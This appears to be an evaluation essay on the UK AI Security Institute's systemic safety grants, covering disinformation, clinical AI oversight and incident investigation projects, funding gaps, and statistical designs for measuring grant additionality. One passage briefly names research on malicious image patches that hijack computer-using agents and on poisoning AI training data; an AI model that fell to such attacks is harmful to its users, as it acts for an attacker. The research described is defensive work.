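The count of 15 crises shows that the problem recurs, but not how common it is. AI played a part in most comparable crises if there were 20 in that period, but was usually absent or unimportant if there were 200. The count also doesn't show how much of the harm would have happened without AI. Earlier research by the same centre suggests that AI played a smaller role in elections. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* quotes Stockwell as saying that AI tools produced only about 4–5% of the disinformation in the European elections.

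The evidence is more useful for deciding how to address financial incentives. When a car hit people at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, inauthentic accounts posted 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker, apparently to earn revenue from engagement. The owners of Channel3Now set it up through a service for people seeking passive income. Both cases support the team's recommendation that Ofcom, the communications regulator, examine these incentives in its consultation on fraudulent advertising. The remedy would also work against fake accounts that don't use AI.

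The team also wants the government to set severity thresholds for these threats and agree procedures for sharing data with AI companies. It is unclear whether Ofcom or ministers have acted on any of this. To reach people who could use its work, the team offered evidence about the 2025 Israel–Iran conflict to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on content. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* brought the recommendation on Ofcom to a national audience. These were useful steps, but they do not show that anyone has used the work.

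The project did well on AISI's first criterion. According to Horton, future research will cover terrorists' use of chatbots to plan attacks, ways to counter the poisoning of AI training data, and the use of AI to debunk false claims during crises. The debunking work would make a good larger project. In an earlier test with 2,000 participants, the chatbot DebunkBot reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by 20%, and some reductions lasted up to two months. However, DebunkBot relies on extensive knowledge about existing theories. On the first night of a riot, the police may not yet have named the suspect, so a chatbot would have few facts to debunk rumours with. A second-phase team could simulate a crisis in which facts arrive hour by hour, and test whether the chatbot helps or just repeats the latest rumour.

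Carl Macrae's project at Nottingham set out to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, he had already looked to air crash investigators for lessons on what to do when AI goes wrong.

An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record, might list an allergy the patient doesn't have. If a tired doctor signs the record, another hospital might withhold the right antibiotic a month later. A good investigation would examine the software version, the doctor's edits and workload, and the hospital's reasons for thinking that doctors would catch such errors. An inquiry that stopped at the doctor's signature would blame the doctor and leave the scribe in use at other clinics.

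It is unclear what the funded year added to this approach. The idea is older than the grant, so an evaluator should credit the programme only for what came after, such as a procedure that investigators have tried on real cases.

Newton's Tree, a company led by Haris Shuaib, won its grant for CLIO, a project on the oversight of large language models in clinics. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Newton's Tree* describes the company's main product, a platform on which hospitals run, monitor and manage several AI tools in live care. The company does not seem to have published any results from CLIO. The lack of published results is weaker evidence of failure than it would be for a university, because a company can put what it learns straight into a product. But the programme's open-source rule applies to CLIO, so any new software should eventually be made public. AISI could also ask how many hospitals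 use the method and what share of a model's errors it catches.

The Health and Safety Executive's project on high-hazard workplaces may be the quickest to affect practice, because the team includes the regulator's own research centre. If the team worked out how an inspector should check an AI system at a chemical plant, inspectors could start doing so before any journal published the method. AISI's announcement gives no design or target for the project, and it is unclear whether the work has changed any guidance. A revised inspection manual would be much better evidence of this project's success than a paper.

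The Oxford team studying agents that operate computers planned to find ways to attack them, develop new safety tests for them and work towards certifying them. Its leader, Adel Bibi, co-wrote *MIP against Agent* (2025), a paper on malicious image patches that can hijack such agents. The paper's acknowledgements list a "UK AISI Fast Grant". This may be the systemic grant, since AISI called those awards fast grants in its first guidance for the programme. But the paper appeared in March 2025, only weeks after the systemic grants were due to begin, so the team must have done most of the work earlier. No public paper appears to name the systemic grant.

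Publicity about a grant can be mistaken for a result. The University of Oxford described AISI's announcement of the 20 awards as a "new national strategy" that Oxford researchers had helped to shape, although AISI had only announced grants. In the same article, Nick Hawes, co-leader of the Oxford project on hard choices, says his team is taking "the first steps" towards AI that helps people structure such decisions. His description is more modest and more useful, because it gives an evaluator something to look for, a working prototype.

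AISI could save outsiders much of this work by publishing one page on each project when it ends. The page would give the question, the method, the main result, anyone who has used the result, and anything that failed. Twenty of these pages would be enough for a hospital to see what it could use and for the next funder to avoid repeating a mistake.

### The second phase

When the first phase opened in October 2024, the UK government said the rest of the £8.5 million would become available "in due course as further phases are launched". AISI expected the first phase's results to guide future funding decisions and promised applicants more information later.

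It is unclear whether AISI ever opened a second phase, or what happened to the remaining £4.5 million. AISI's overview of its grants does not mention a second phase, but it seems to date from spring 2025, when the first projects had barely started, so the omission is only weak evidence that none opened. AISI may still have planned to spend the money, lost it in a later budget or moved it to another scheme. That scheme could have been the Challenge Fund, which also covers societal resilience, but there is no evidence of a transfer.

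The sum could have paid for nine grants of £500,000, each large enough to compare several hospitals over two or three years, or for another 22 grants of the original size.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been clearer about the Alignment Project. A second round was expected in summer 2026. When it became unlikely to happen that year, the programme said so on its website, so researchers could look for funding elsewhere. AISI could do the same for systemic safety researchers in one sentence.

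The uncertainty also affects how to judge the first phase, because finding a promising direction for a larger grant is much less useful if there is no larger grant. The health service, a charity or another government could still fund the next step, but only if they know what the first teams found.

### What a gap in funding does

AISI planned to learn from the first phase before starting the second, which made a funding gap likely. Even if it had opened the next call on the day the final results arrived and kept to the first round's 16-week timetable, successful teams would have gone almost four months without money. To avoid the gap, AISI would have had to open the call in about month eight and judge the projects on interim findings.

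A short project can lose staff before its money runs out. A researcher on a 12-month contract will probably start applying for jobs by month eight or nine. If she leaves two months early, the project loses a sixth of her time, while a three-year project would lose an eighteenth. The project also loses her knowledge of the ward and the trust she has built with its nurses.

Research on AI in use is particularly vulnerable to interruption because the team cannot go back and observe what it missed, whereas a mathematician can resume work on a proof months later. If a hospital updates its AI tool while the research is paused, the team loses the chance to observe how staff adjust to the new version in the first weeks. The hospital's permission for the research may also lapse, and a new manager may not renew it.

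Bridging grants would limit the damage. At the £9,000 a month assumed in the earlier budget, employing one researcher for four more months costs £36,000. Doing this for the five most promising teams would cost £180,000, or 4% of the £4.5 million. This may not save money on salaries. If a replacement needs three months to learn the job, the team wastes only £27,000, and only if it wins a second grant. The reason to bridge is to keep the permissions and the unbroken record, so the funder should offer it only to teams that would otherwise lose access to a hospital or workplace.

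### Comparing funded and refused teams

To measure additionality, an evaluator has to estimate what the winners would have done without the grants. The obvious comparison is with the 62 teams that reached the AI Security Institute's shortlist of 82 but were not funded.

The evaluator could ask all 82 teams whether they carried out their proposed research, with money from any source. If 95% of the funded teams and 30% of the refused teams did, the difference of 65 percentage points would be a first estimate of additionality. It would mean that the £4 million bought about £2.6 million of new research, so each £1 of new research cost £1.54.

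With so few teams, however, a small difference could easily be chance. For a yes-or-no outcome, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is roughly:

*difference = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))*

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of funded and refused teams, and *p* is the overall share of teams that answer yes. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. A *p* of 0.5 is the most cautious assumption. With 20 and 62 teams:

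*difference = 2.8 × √(0.25 × (1/20 + 1/62)) = 0.36*

So the study could reliably detect only differences of about 36 percentage points or more. That is enough to show whether grants make projects happen, where a gap of 65 points is quite possible, but the study is too small to measure most of the outcomes a minister would care about. If regulators or hospitals used the work of 25% of the funded teams and 10% of the refused ones, the grants would have had an impressive effect, but the study would probably miss it. Detecting that difference would take nearly 100 teams in each group.

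Tracking down more refused teams would add little precision, because there are only 20 funded teams to compare them with. Even an unlimited number of refused teams would only lower the threshold from 36 points to 31. Similarly, if only 40 of the 62 refused teams replied, the threshold would only rise to 38. The larger worry is that the teams that gave up might be the least likely to reply. AISI could reduce this problem by requiring applicants to agree to a follow-up survey and by checking public records of papers and grants.

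The comparison has a more serious flaw because the panel tried to pick the best projects. Strong teams are more likely to find money elsewhere, so the winners would probably have gone ahead without a grant more often than the refused teams did. If half of the winners would have gone ahead anyway, instead of 30%, the real effect is 45 points and each £1 of new research cost £2.22. The comparison would also overstate the grants' effect on outcomes such as influence on a regulator, because better teams would have had more influence even without the grant.

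An evaluator can reduce the bias by comparing only the teams just above and just below the panel's cut-off, since these should be of similar quality. But with ten teams on each side, the smallest detectable difference rises to 63 points. AISI can also depart from the panel's ranking, so the cut-off would not fully determine which teams get funded.

### Larger and randomised rounds

More awards reduce the role of chance, and a lottery removes the bias. A panel could shortlist 82 teams, fund the ten best outright, and choose ten more by lot from the 30 next best. The evaluator would then compare the ten winners of the draw with the 20 losers. The table gives the smallest difference each design could detect, calculated with the same formula.

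| Design | Funded teams | Refused teams | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first round as it was | 20 | 62 | 36 points |
| Three rounds like it | 60 | 186 | 21 points |
| Five rounds like it | 100 | 310 | 16 points |
| One lottery for ten awards among 30 teams | 10 | 20 | 54 points |
| Five such lotteries | 50 | 100 | 24 points |

A single lottery would therefore be less precise than the ordinary comparison. After five rounds, the lottery could detect a difference as small as 24 points, and team quality could not explain that difference. This is probably more useful than the ordinary comparison, which could detect a 16-point difference but has an unknown bias. The lottery's result would apply only to middling teams, but these are the teams a funder would add or drop if its budget changed.

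The Alignment Project's shortlist, with about 60 funded teams and 41 refused ones, would already allow a somewhat more precise comparison, with a threshold of 28 points. AISI could follow up both programmes with the same questions to learn whether researchers who study models find other money more easily than those who study hospitals. The earlier evidence on private donors suggests they do.

None of this needs a large budget. Spending two hours on each of the 82 systemic applicants would take 164 hours and cost about £10,000 at £60 an hour, or 0.25% of the £4 million. The evaluator should do it twice, perhaps one year and three years after the awards. A year is long enough to see whether the research happened, but regulators may need longer to act on it. One that reads a report in February may not change its rules until the following year.

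Evaluators can judge uptake by examining each of the 20 projects individually, since there are too few for statistics. The most convincing method is to ask the intended users about their plans before the findings reach them. An evaluator could have asked Ofcom in January 2026 whether it planned to examine the money behind AI disinformation. If Ofcom had no such plan, then read the Turing report and put the question in its consultation, the grant would deserve much of the credit. If the question was already in the draft, Ofcom would have asked it anyway, though the report may have improved the wording.
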